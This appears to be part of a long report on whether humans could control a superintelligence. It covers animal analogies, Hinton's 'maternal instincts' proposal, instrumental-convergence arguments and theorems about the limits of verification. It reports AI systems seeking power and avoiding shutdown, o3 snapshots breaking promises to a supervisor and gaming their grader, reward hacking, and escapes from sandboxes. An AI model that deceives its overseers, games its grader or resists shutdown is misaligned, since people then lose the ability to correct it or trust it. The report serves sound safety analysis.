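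The fungus has no nerve cells, yet it controls how an ant spends its last hours. If "more capable" means more intelligent, this refutes "never". But the fungus wins because it is far better at manipulating an ant's body from inside, which is the one task that decides this conflict, so in that sense it is the more capable of the two. Natural selection also had countless fungi to work with, most of which failed. People who want to control a superintelligence can't risk so many failures.

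Humans have faced a parasite like this too. The Guinea worm grows inside a person for about a year, then emerges through a burning blister, usually on the leg. People often put the leg in water to relieve the pain, and the worm releases its larvae there, which can infect others who drink the water. Once people understood how the worm spread, they could filter their water and keep patients out of ponds. There is still no vaccine or drug, but the Carter Center, which leads the eradication campaign, estimates that annual cases fell from 3.5 million in 1986 to 15 in 2024.

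Pests are a different kind of exception because they escape human control without controlling humans. *Intercepting the first rat ashore* (Russell, Towns and colleagues, 2005) describes how researchers fitted a rat with a radio collar and released it on a small rat-free island in New Zealand. The rat evaded their traps, bait and dogs for 18 weeks and at one point swam 400 metres to another island. They caught it in a trap baited with penguin meat.

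One rat evaded a team of experts who knew exactly what they were looking for. With enough money and poison, people can do much better, and by 2018 they had cleared all of South Georgia, a large island in the South Atlantic, of rats. Still, hiding can be easier than finding, even when the searcher is far more intelligent. An overseer AI may therefore miss some dangerous projects even if it is smarter than the people running them. Humans might also struggle to catch an escaped AI system.

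### Which cases are control

| Weaker and stronger side | How the weaker side gets its way | If the stronger side refuses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baby and mother | Crying, and the mother's care | The baby can only protest | Influence |
| Cat and owner | A purr with a cry-like note | The cat waits or looks elsewhere | Influence |
| Cuckoo chick and reed warbler | Calls that imitate a full brood | The chick starves | Influence |
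| Honeyguide and hunter | Useful information | The bird loses its wax | Influence |
| Fungus and ant | Direct access to the body | The ant usually can't refuse | Control, in a narrow sense |
| Rat and trapper | Hiding | The rat keeps hiding | Neither |

In most of these cases, the weaker species uses something the stronger one had already evolved. Cats and cuckoos, for instance, give signals that trigger parental care. The honeyguide relies on people's taste for honey, and the Guinea worm on their wish to cool a burn. The fungus uses the ant's own muscles.

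This makes the exceptions poor models for controlling AI. A superintelligence wouldn't automatically have such a motive or weakness for humans to use. If it had one by accident, it might notice and remove it, much as people did with the Guinea worm. The baby is a more promising model, because a mother who understands why crying moves her usually doesn't want to stop caring. Geoffrey Hinton has based a proposal on this difference.

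### Hinton's AI mothers

Hinton presented the idea at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. Egan reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* that Hinton first dismissed the usual plan of keeping AI systems submissive. Hinton said that systems much smarter than people would find ways around any restriction and might manipulate us as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with sweets. He expects any capable AI agent to adopt two subgoals, staying alive and gaining more control, because both help with almost any other goal.

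His alternative is to build "maternal instincts" into AI systems, so that they still care about people once they are more powerful. He bases this on a mother and her baby, the only precedent he knows of. He admitted that he didn't know how to do this technically, but said researchers urgently need to work on it.

He explained this more fully in an interview with Zhao (2025), *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. A baby can control its mother, he said, because evolution made her unable to bear its crying, gave her hormones that reward her for being kind, and made her genuinely care. We would have to do for AI what evolution did for mothers, and make it care more about us than about itself.

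Hinton argues that even if a superintelligence could delete the instinct by rewriting its own code, it wouldn't want to. Most mothers would turn down an offer to switch off their maternal feelings, because they know their babies would suffer.

This is a good argument, but it works equally well for a motive that the builders got slightly wrong. An AI mother that cared about keeping people safe but not about their freedom would foresee that a correction would make people less safe, so it would have just as much reason to protect its mistaken version of care. Hinton's argument explains why a motive might last, but not how to give an AI the right one.

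Hinton told Zhao that the aim should be to make a superintelligence not want to take over, since a much smarter system could do so if it wanted. In this report's terms, he is proposing alignment and giving up on control, although he describes the baby as controlling its mother. If the AI mother and its human babies disagreed about something important, the humans could show distress but could not overrule the AI.

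His view of rogue systems is close to step 4 of the lion argument. He thinks only other superintelligences could control a rogue one, so the remaining AI mothers would "maybe" restrain it. This requires most of them to have the right instinct. If one company trained them all the same way, they could share the same flaw.

An AI mother would also have to decide whose wishes to follow. Hinton himself says that people's values conflict so much that aligning AI with them is like drawing a line parallel to two lines at right angles. The mother would have more than eight billion children, some of them at war with each other, and she could care about them all without knowing whose side to take.

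Hinton still supports the proposal in 2026, but modestly. He told a Toronto conference in April that it was "the best I can do here, so far", according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*. Vegas PBS's *The Future of AI* shows him repeating at that year's Ai4 conference that AI systems will outthink us and that we must work out how to make them benevolent.

He doesn't rely on benevolence alone. *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October, he and hundreds of other scientists called for an international body to record containment failures and set containment standards for AI models that can hack. Such limits could matter a great deal while AI systems are still weak enough to contain and nobody knows how to make them care.

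### What the critics say

The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that maternal care depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers don't have. Boran (2026) summarises his argument in *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles* and adds that a machine could at best simulate caring, and that simulated care wouldn't guarantee how the machine behaves once its incentives change.

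The mouse experiment supports Thagard's account of how mothers work, since a hormone changed how the mice responded to pups. It doesn't prove that only hormones can produce reliable care. For human safety, what an AI mother feels matters less than whether she keeps protecting people when it requires sacrifice and nobody can make her. Boran's point about incentives is still serious, though. A system that behaves kindly while people can switch it off may do so because it cares or because kindness benefits it, and we may not be able to tell which from its behaviour alone.

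Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, asks whether the maternal instinct exists, and Boran argues that the idea is partly a myth that ignores how varied motherhood is. Hinton needs only some mechanism that makes care likely, not the same instinct in every mother. But the variation is still a problem for him, because human care fails often enough to fill foundling homes, and a faithful copy of it would not be reliable enough for a superintelligence.

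Boran also calls the proposal sexist because it treats care and self-sacrifice as naturally female. Calling the instinct "parental" would meet part of this objection without changing the technical problem. A new name is less able to answer her other objection, which is that the few powerful companies building these systems need governance and accountability rather than a metaphor that excuses them.

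Fei-Fei Li, who created the image database that helped start the modern AI boom, rejects the whole picture. Egan quotes her call for AI that preserves "human dignity and human agency". *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* (Buntz, 2026) reports that at the 2026 conference she insisted that AI is a tool, and that Andrew Ng, who once led Google Brain, disputed that it is becoming a separate species. Hinton pointed to recent cases of AI systems escaping the restricted environments companies had put them in. Those cases make it harder to treat AI agents as ordinary tools, though they don't prove that future systems will be uncontrollable.

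Li's point about agency holds even if Hinton is right about the danger. A good mother overrules her baby for its own good, but the baby eventually grows up and makes its own decisions. Humans might never catch up with a superintelligence, so they could stay in the baby's position permanently. Hinton would presumably answer that this is better than extinction, and it probably is, but accepting his proposal would still mean giving up the final say.

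Emmett Shear, briefly interim chief executive of OpenAI, told the 2025 conference that people should build collaborative relationships with AI systems instead of trying to instil human values in them. The honeyguide shows that two very different species can cooperate without either controlling the other. But the partnership lasts only while each has something the other wants, so Shear would need to explain what humans could still offer a system that does everything better than they do.

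## Ask what changes when the weaker party builds the stronger one

Lions didn't create humans and had no say in what humans want. AI developers create the systems people fear losing control of, so they can try to give those systems motives that don't conflict with ours. Hinton's proposal to build maternal instincts into AI is one way to use this advantage. The size of the advantage depends on how much of the finished system the developers determine.

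### What developers choose and what they don't

A modern AI model is a neural network, a huge set of numbers that determines how the model responds to an input. Nobody sets these numbers by hand. In reinforcement learning, a central part of the training, the model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the attempt, and software adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers control most of what surrounds this process:

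- The training data. They can leave out instructions for making weapons, for example, and add examples of the behaviour they want.
- The objectives. They choose the tasks and what the grader rewards.
- The hardware. The model runs on chips that people can switch off.
- The timing of release. A company can keep a model in the lab, and it can decide which accounts and machines the model may use.
- Testing in copies. Developers can put thousands of copies in staged situations and go back to an earlier version if the new one behaves badly.

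Some researchers intervene inside the network itself, a kind of access that lions never had to human brains. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes using a monitor to catch models cheating during training. The method stores what a model learns from the detected cheating in a separate set of numbers, which the researchers delete afterwards. In small models with simple monitors, this prevented cheating, including kinds that the monitor couldn't detect.

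Developers can't directly choose what the network learns to pursue, because the grader scores what a model does, and different motives can produce the same behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an AI agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It had learned to run right, which had earned as much reward in training as looking for the coin. As *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues, training constrains a model's motives even less than it constrains its actions.

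Testing can't fully close this gap. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) distinguishes situations in which an AI could successfully go rogue from those in which it couldn't. Developers can test a model repeatedly in the safe situations, but they need to know what it will do in the dangerous ones. They can give it a fake opportunity to escape, but a capable model may recognise that it is fake.

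### Would a superintelligence want power?

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and long led AI research at Meta, thinks the fear of AI takeover is mistaken. "Equating intelligence with dominance is the main fallacy of the whole debate", he wrote on Twitter in 2023. The smartest people don't rule the rest of us, and many have no wish to. LeCun thinks humans want to dominate because we evolved as a social species with hierarchies. Chimpanzees, baboons and wolves want to dominate too, but he says orangutans, which are clever and mostly solitary, don't. He expects people to design AI systems that resemble a politician's staff, who are often smarter than their boss but don't want the boss's job.

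LeCun is probably right that intelligence doesn't create a drive to dominate. But a more intelligent species can harm another without wanting to dominate it, as humans have harmed lions. LeCun's example, the orangutan, is critically endangered largely because people hunted it and cleared its forests for timber and palm oil.

The comparison with staff also has problems. A politician's advisers are only slightly smarter than their boss, if at all, and the boss can call on the law, the police and other advisers. Even so, some subordinates take over. Stalin built much of his power as general secretary of the Communist Party, a post his rivals considered administrative.

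The usual reply to LeCun doesn't assume a drive to dominate either. Steve Omohundro gave an early version in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom developed it further:

1. An AI system has a goal that depends on how the world turns out, and it chooses the actions that it predicts will serve this goal best.
2. Almost any such goal is easier to achieve with more money, computing power and freedom to act.
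3. The system can't pursue its goal after someone shuts it down, and it may pursue a different one after someone retrains it.
4. A capable planner will notice this, whatever its goal is.
5. It therefore has a reason to gain resources, to avoid shutdown and retraining, and to get around people who stand in its way.

Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if it's switched off, so it has a reason to protect itself even though nobody gave it a survival instinct. Suppose the robot succeeds 95% of the time when left alone, and there is a 10% chance that someone switches it off first. Its overall chance of success is 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%. If it could disable the switch, but the short delay lowered the 95% to 94%, a robot whose only goal was to fetch coffee would disable it.

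*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves that in many simple decision problems, most possible goals favour keeping options open. For example, a robot might have a choice between letting people switch it off and staying on to pick one of nine other outcomes. If it ranks all ten outcomes at random, being switched off comes first only one time in ten. But developers don't choose goals at random, so we can't infer from the theorem what goals a trained system will have.

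The reply depends on several assumptions that people who repeat it often leave out. The system's goal has to concern the state of the world, because a system that tries only to translate the sentence in front of it has no use for a bank account. The goal also has to be ambitious or long-lasting enough to make extra resources worth acquiring, which fetching one coffee usually isn't. Finally, taking power has to look feasible, because a system that expects to fail does better by cooperating, at least for now.

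Most importantly, the system will disable the switch only if nothing else it cares about outweighs the gain. Disabling the switch raises the robot's chance of success by 8.5 percentage points. If the robot were as averse to disabling the switch as to a 10-point drop in its chance of success, it would leave the switch alone. At higher stakes the gain could be much larger, so the aversion would have to be stronger.

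Companies are already building AI agents for long projects in the real world, so the assumptions about worldly and lasting goals are becoming more realistic. The main disagreement is over the last assumption. LeCun takes for granted that designers can make a system care about staying subordinate, but his critics reply that nobody knows how to do this reliably.

### What reinforcement learning teaches

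Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to please its grader instead of its users or developers. These motives usually lead to the same behaviour, so the researchers had to make them conflict.

They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For the first copy, the documents described a grader that preferred single quotation marks in computer code and an OpenAI leadership that preferred double ones. The documents for the second copy swapped these preferences. If the model follows the grader, the first copy will use more single quotation marks than the second, and if it follows the leadership, the first copy will use fewer.

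The researchers checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, the leadership or users. It usually identified which of the three a model had been trained to please, but in three of four sets of tasks, the user-pleasing model appeared to favor the grader slightly.

The team then examined four snapshots of o3, an OpenAI model, from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later snapshots sided more strongly with the grader. When the documents set users against the leadership, with no grader involved, the results changed much less. The trend was clear in two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed in the other two.

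In the most worrying result, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but it needed the tool to complete its task. A late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded completing tasks and the leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time when it had learned the reverse. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late snapshot's honesty therefore depended heavily on whether it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. A similar pattern appeared in a task that gave the model an incentive to falsify reports to a regulator.

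These snapshots had no safety training, so the results don't show how the released o3 behaves. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. This was a project for a training course and used a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning makes models side with the grader.

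People often confuse this tendency, called reward-seeking, with reward hacking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives an example of each without the other. A boat in a video game that spins in circles to collect points is hacking its reward, because its designers didn't intend this, but it isn't seeking reward, because it has no concept of a grader. A model that decides not to cheat on a coding task because the grader might catch it is seeking reward without hacking anything. It behaves as its developers want, but for a reason that may disappear when nobody is checking. A fall in cheating is therefore weak evidence that a model's motives have improved.

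### Why such habits spread

This can happen without anyone intending it. *Physics of RL* starts from the idea that reinforcement learning strengthens any pattern of thought that goes along with high reward. Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 5% of its attempts, and those attempts succeed 70% of the time, compared with 60% for the rest. If the developers train the model to imitate only its successful attempts, the odds that it thinks about the grader grow by a factor of 70/60 each round. After 20 rounds, it does so in about 53% of its attempts, and after 40 rounds, in about 96%.

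Varied training can favour such a habit even more. If developers spread the same amount of training over a hundred kinds of task, a trick that works in only one kind gets little practice, while asking what the grader wants can help in all of them. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still take over if the training is varied enough.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, turns this kind of reasoning into a general mathematical framework. The framework breaks down the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training so that researchers can measure them, and the team tested it on real training runs. It predicts that with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

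However, honestly doing what the developers intended also works across many tasks, as long as the graders reward it. Which strategy spreads should depend on how common each is at the start and how often graders reward something the developers didn't want, both of which developers can influence.

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, tried to train good habits that carry over to new situations. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and caution. In 44 of 53 separate evaluations, the resulting model did better than one trained on the usual data with the same computing power, and it did significantly worse in only three. Even when all the new conversations were about health, the model cheated less at coding and was less deceptive.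 It isn't clear how widely this works. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on one small open model but got much weaker results on others.

These results are encouraging, but a reward-seeker might also do well on many of the evaluations, because it would try to do whatever each grader rewards. Recent models also remained relatively weak on corrigibility, which is an AI system's acceptance of correction, replacement or shutdown by the people responsible for it. This weakness matters more than most because corrigibility would let people repair the others.

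Google's tests of its Gemini 4 Argon model are also some evidence against the fear that every highly capable system is already looking for ways to escape human control. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that the model didn't sabotage safety monitoring, even in tests built to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it did try to game its grading. If the fear were correct, we would expect at least some sabotage in tests like these. The result is weaker evidence about a future system that is better at recognising tests or has a real chance of getting away with sabotage.

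### Foxes, dogs and their breeders

Domestication is a closer comparison than lions, because breeders have shaped what animals want. In 1959 the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in Siberia for tameness. His colleague Lyudmila Trut describes the results in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). In each generation the team bred only from the tamest animals, usually no more than a fifth of the females and a twentieth of the males. By the sixth generation, some pups whimpered for attention and licked people. Such pups made up 18% of the tenth generation and 35% of the twentieth.

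*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traces Belyaev's foxes to Canadian fur farms, where people had been breeding foxes since the nineteenth century and some were already tame. Still, Belyaev's team made friendliness much more common without knowing how a fox's brain produces it. This lends some support to LeCun's view that designers can shape motives separately from intelligence.

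AI developers can adjust a model thousands of times in a few weeks, while the fox breeders had to wait a year for each generation. But the breeders were always more powerful than the foxes. The foxes lived in cages, and one wrongly judged tame could bite someone but couldn't take over the farm. They also weren't becoming cleverer than their breeders, whereas AI companies train their models to be obedient and more capable at the same time.

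The foxes also didn't know what the test was for, so a fox that stayed calm when someone reached into its cage had no reason to fake it. The o3 snapshots sometimes reasoned explicitly about what a grader would reward, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of their motives than it was for the foxes.

Even very long domestication leaves some failures. Dogs have lived with people for at least 14,000 years and still bite millions of us every year. We accept this because a dog that turns on its owner does limited damage, but the damage from a superintelligence might not be limited.

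### How much the designer's advantage is worth

The lion comparison is only about who would win a conflict, not how likely one is. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a superintelligence's aims conflict with ours, and a 90% chance that it would win the resulting conflict. The risk that humans lose to it is then 9%. Developers could halve that risk by halving the chance of conflicting aims, without making humans any stronger.

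This is a serious objection to step 3 of the argument, that humans will not be able to control more capable AI systems. Less intelligent designers could keep control if they can build a system that accepts the limits they set. But the objection is only as strong as their ability to tell whether they have succeeded, and at present they can shape a model's behaviour much better than they can verify its motives. The claim that humans will not be able to control such systems reliably enough therefore still stands. When a company presents evidence that its model is aligned, it's worth checking whether a model that was only trying to please its grader would have passed the same tests.

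The advantage may also shrink over time, because AI systems already do a growing share of the research that goes into their successors. If a flawed model helps choose the training data and graders for a more capable one, it could pass on its flaws before anyone notices them. An overseer AI would go through the same kind of training, and its builders would find it just as hard to tell what it had learned to pursue.

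## Separate what mathematics rules out from what it allows

The theorems cited against controlling a superintelligence are correct, but they rule out much less than people often claim. Some writers argue from them that control is mathematically impossible, so better ways of verifying an AI system's motives won't help much. If that were true, step 1 of the lion argument would hold in its strongest form, "never", without the lion comparison. Other results show that a weak checker can catch a far more powerful system lying.

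### Control needs enough responses

*An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) describes control as a game played on a table of letters. A disturbance picks a row, then the controller sees the row and picks a column. The letter where they meet is the outcome.

| | Response α | Response β | Response γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbance 1 | b | a | c |
| Disturbance 2 | a | c | b |
| Disturbance 3 | c | b | a |

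A controller can always produce an *a* by answering disturbance 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. If α were its only response, the result could be any of the three letters, depending on the disturbance.

Ashby's law of requisite variety generalises this. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the formula:

*V(E)* ≥ *V(D)* − *V(R)* − *K*

*V(D)*, *V(R)* and *V(E)* are the variety of the disturbances, the responses and the outcomes, where variety means the logarithm of the number of possibilities. *K* is the variety that passive protection removes before the controller acts. Subtracting logarithms corresponds to dividing the original numbers, so without passive protection the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. With 100 disturbances and 10 responses, at least 10 outcomes remain.

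A controller with only 10 responses to 100 disturbances must use the same response for at least 10 of them. The law assumes that the same response never turns two different disturbances into the same outcome, so those disturbances lead to at least 10 different outcomes.

Yampolskiy cites this law as evidence that people can't control advanced AI. But the law concerns how many responses a controller has, not how intelligent it is. A genius guarding a prison who can only press or not press a single button has two responses, fewer than a dull machine with a stored list of 100.

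The assumption about outcomes also matters, as one of Ashby's exercises shows. A butler doesn't know which of three guests is coming to dinner. Mr A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs B only gin or brandy, and Mr C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The butler has whisky, gin and sherry, but he needs only the gin and sherry, because sherry satisfies both men. Many safety measures also use one response against many threats. A bank can stop a thousand different frauds by declining the payment. A working off switch would stop many different plans in the same way, provided the AI system can't disable it and people use it in time.

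A controller can also cut the number of disturbances. Ashby contrasts a fencer without armour, who must parry every thrust, with a tortoise, whose shell makes most blows harmless without any skill. If a shell reduced the 100 disturbances to 20, the minimum number of outcomes would fall from 10 to 2. For an AI system, the shell might be a narrow channel to the outside world. A system that can send its operators only one of 16 messages at a time can disturb them in at most 16 ways per message, however intelligent it is.

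The law still describes a real danger. A superintelligence with internet access might find thousands of ways to cause harm with no common remedy, so people would need a response to each. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) apply the law to AI and point out that responses must also be strong and frequent enough. A heater too weak for a blizzard fails, and so does a thermostat that measures the temperature once a year. The paper also distinguishes what a system can do from what it will do, since somebody may have set a powerful heater never to run at full power. Similarly, a company that could shut down its best-selling model but never would has one fewer response than it appears to have.

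### No single test works for every program

A more ambitious argument starts from the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a perfect tester existed, you could write a contrary program that reads another program's code and uses the tester to check whether that program stops when it reads its own code. The contrary program then runs forever if the tester outputs yes, and stops if it outputs no. When the contrary program is given its own code, either output is wrong, so no perfect tester can exist.

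Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, extend this to harm:

1. Take any program and any input to it.
2. Write a second program that runs the first one in isolation and, if it ever stops, harms people.
3. The second program is harmful exactly when the first one stops.
4. A perfect test for harm would therefore solve the halting problem, so there is no such test.

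Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that no test can perfectly detect a property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, which covers nearly everything one might want to know about what programs do. Suppose a certain safe program has the property and a program that never produces output lacks it. (If it's the other way round, the same proof works with the roles swapped.) To find out whether some other program halts, we can build a new program that first runs it and then behaves exactly like the safe one. The new program has the property if the first part halts; otherwise it never produces output and lacks the property. A perfect test for the property would therefore again solve the halting problem.

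These proofs rule out a test that covers every program, always gives an answer and is never wrong. A test with only two of these features may well exist. For safety, the easiest to give up is the guarantee of an answer. *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) describes programs that examine other programs and report "halts", "doesn't halt" or "unknown". A cautious gatekeeper could reject any program that gets an "unknown".

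Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as a control strategy that must stop a superintelligence when there is reason to predict harm and allow it to act otherwise. A gatekeeper that runs only programs with a valid proof of harmlessness would fail this definition, because it would reject some harmless programs that nobody could prove harmless. But if its definition of harm was right, it would never let a harmful program through. Most people worried about superintelligence would gladly give up some harmless programs for that guarantee.

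The proofs also don't rule out proving something about a particular program. For example, we can prove that a program that just prints "hello" and exits will stop. Yampolskiy, who thinks superintelligence is uncontrollable, agrees that people can fully verify a program that plays noughts and crosses. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. They recommend building AI systems from operations already proved aligned, so that the guarantee comes from the design and nobody has to test an arbitrary model afterwards.

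Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this reply. They argue that verification works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, whereas a superintelligence would need a Turing-complete language, one that can express any computation, and would take the state of the whole world as input. But although people can write programs in such a language that nobody can analyse, they can also write simple ones like the "hello" program. Their stronger argument is that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence simple enough to verify. That may well be true, but it is a judgement about engineering and doesn't follow from Turing's proof.

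Popular versions of the argument often treat the lack of a general test for safety as proof that no AI system can be certified safe. *Why humans won’t control superhuman AIs*, a forum post, correctly reports that Rice's theorem leaves "no general way" to decide whether an AI will ever make a harmful decision. It then concludes that nobody can certify an AI system as safe across all its future behaviour, which the theorem doesn't show. The post makes a similar mistake with Gödel's incompleteness theorems. They show that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, but not that the safety of a given AI system is one of those statements.

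The proofs of these theorems don't depend on how intelligent the tester is, and even a superintelligence can't solve the halting problem. So if the theorems supported step 1 by showing that humans could not control AI, they would also show that an overseer AI could not. The lion argument's conclusion would then fail along with its critics' objections.

Real computers have finite memory, so a tester could in principle check every state a computer can be in. In practice there are far too many states, since even one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 of them, a number with nearly 2,500 digits. Useful proofs depend on a program's structure, which lets a short argument cover a huge number of cases.

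### The forty stubborn machines

Alfonseca and colleagues used a puzzle called the busy beaver to illustrate how hard it is to predict programs. The puzzle is about Turing machines, very simple imaginary computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape. One version asks how long a machine with a given number of internal states can run on a blank tape before it stops. To answer this, you have to know which machines never stop. In 2016, nobody knew whether about 40 machines with only five states ever stop, and they reasoned that a superintelligence must be harder to predict than these.

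People have since resolved all of them. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how an online group, most of whose members had no academic post, worked out whether each of 181,385,789 five-state machines ever stops. They wrote many testers, each of which recognised certain kinds of endless behaviour. None of the testers could settle the last thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of these takes more than 10^51 steps to settle into a repeating pattern, so running it would never have given the answer. The group then checked the whole argument with Coq, a program that verifies proofs. Of the machines that stop, the longest-running takes 47,176,870 steps. In 1990 another busy beaver researcher, Allen Brady, had predicted that nobody would ever prove this.

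There is no universal method, but people found the right answer in every case by combining partial methods and working through the remaining cases by hand.

Persistence is not guaranteed to work. Even some six-state machines seem to involve very hard mathematics. Researchers have built a 25-state machine that stops only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem from 1742, is false. Another, with 744 states, stops only if the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are distributed, is false. A 748-state machine searches for a contradiction in the usual axioms of set theory. If those axioms are consistent, the machine never stops, but nobody can prove this from the axioms.

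Our standard methods of proof can therefore fail even on a small program. This is a good reason not to build a powerful AI system first and look for a proof afterwards. The busy beaver group had to analyze every machine, however difficult, but someone who wants a provable program can choose one that is easy to reason about.

### An impossibility proof to practise on

Papers with new impossibility results about AI appear regularly, and some reach conclusions that their theorems don't support. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) is a useful example because its mistake is easy to see once pointed out.

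The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity, because a short program can print them. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record can print it. Hasan encodes each AI decision as a string containing the situation, the AI's action and the policy the AI had to follow. The string is compliant if the action obeys the policy.

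Hasan's theorem is that any reliable proof system has some limit beyond which it can't prove statements of the form "this string is compliant *and* its complexity is greater than *n*". Suppose it could prove such a statement for *n* equal to one billion. You could then write a program that searches all possible proofs until it finds a proof of such a statement, then prints the string. The program would need only the search instructions and the number one billion, which takes 30 bits to write down, so it might be a few thousand bits long. Yet it would print a string that supposedly no program of a billion bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction.

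This is correct, and it closely follows a result that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. You could replace "compliant" with an unrelated property and the argument would be the same, because the hard part is proving that a string is complex.

Hasan then infers that no fixed proof system can certify all compliant strings above a given complexity. This doesn't follow, because you can certify that a string complies without proving anything about its complexity. Suppose the policy is that the last bit must be 0. Half of all strings of any length comply, which satisfies Hasan's assumption that compliant strings are plentiful, and many of them are extremely complex. Anyone can certify each of them by checking the last bit. For example, you can prove that a string of a million coin flips followed by a 0 complies, even though you probably can't prove that it is complex.

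As a remedy, Hasan recommends that each AI decision come with its own proof of compliance. This is sensible, but by the corollary, there are some complicated policies for which a given proof system can't certify every compliant case. Hasan's argument doesn't show that any useful safety policy is one of these policies.

The same check works on other impossibility arguments. It replaces "safe" with a rule so simple that anyone can verify it. If the argument would still conclude that nobody can verify the rule, the argument contains a mistake.

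### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that an algorithm can, in principle, check one fixed, finite system. His main concern is a system that keeps modifying itself, as many people expect advanced AI to do.

Gumbau Mezquita's theorem applies to a rule for self-modification that would make at least one safe system unsafe. Given such a rule and some technical conditions, no algorithm can tell for every system whether the next modification will change its safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same safety status. He concludes that people can certify a system's lasting safety only once its behaviour has stopped changing, and that such a system is no longer general.

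A program could print 2, then rewrite itself to print 4, then 6, and so on forever. Adding 2 to an even number always gives an even number, so no version of the program will ever print an odd one. This remains true even if the same rewriting rule would turn another program, such as one that prints 0, into one that prints 1. The theorem rules out a test that works for all self-modifying systems, but the argument draws a conclusion about each of them, which is the same leap the popular arguments make.

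Nobody would call this program intelligent, and a general AI might change itself in ways that people can't follow. But the AI's designers could have it reject any change that doesn't come with a proof that it preserves a certain rule. Gumbau Mezquita points out that the system would then have to forgo useful changes whose safety was too hard to prove. How much usefulness it would lose is still an open question, which his theorem doesn't settle.

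He also applies the argument to AI systems that supervise other AI systems, which would include an overseer AI. He argues that a supervisor weaker than the system it watches will have blind spots, and that one strong enough to have none must itself be a general AI that needs supervision. Adding more supervisors doesn't solve the problem, because nobody has certified the one at the top.

This argument relies on treating any Turing-complete system as a general AI. An old home computer is also Turing-complete, apart from its limited memory, but it is not a general AI. The top-level supervisor could be a small, fixed program that only checks proofs, and people could inspect every line of it. The regress is a more serious problem for a supervisor that has to use judgement, for example to decide whether a research project is dangerous. A proof checker can't make that decision, and people would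 still need some reason to trust the supervisor's judgement.

Gumbau Mezquita's argument about testing is stronger. For any finite set of test cases, he constructs a system that passes all of them and misbehaves on every other input. Perfect test scores therefore can't prove that a system is safe, which is one reason developers struggle to verify a model's motives. But he goes too far when he says that every checker can inspect only a limited part of a system's behaviour. A proof can cover infinitely many cases without testing any of them. For example, we can prove that a program that doubles whole numbers will never return an odd number.

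### When checking is easier than finding

Other results in mathematics are much more encouraging for the weaker side. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some patience. Checking that 83 × 97 works takes one multiplication, and the check is reliable even if an untrustworthy superintelligence supplied the answer. With numbers hundreds of digits long, the search can be too hard for all the world's computers, while the check still takes a fraction of a second.

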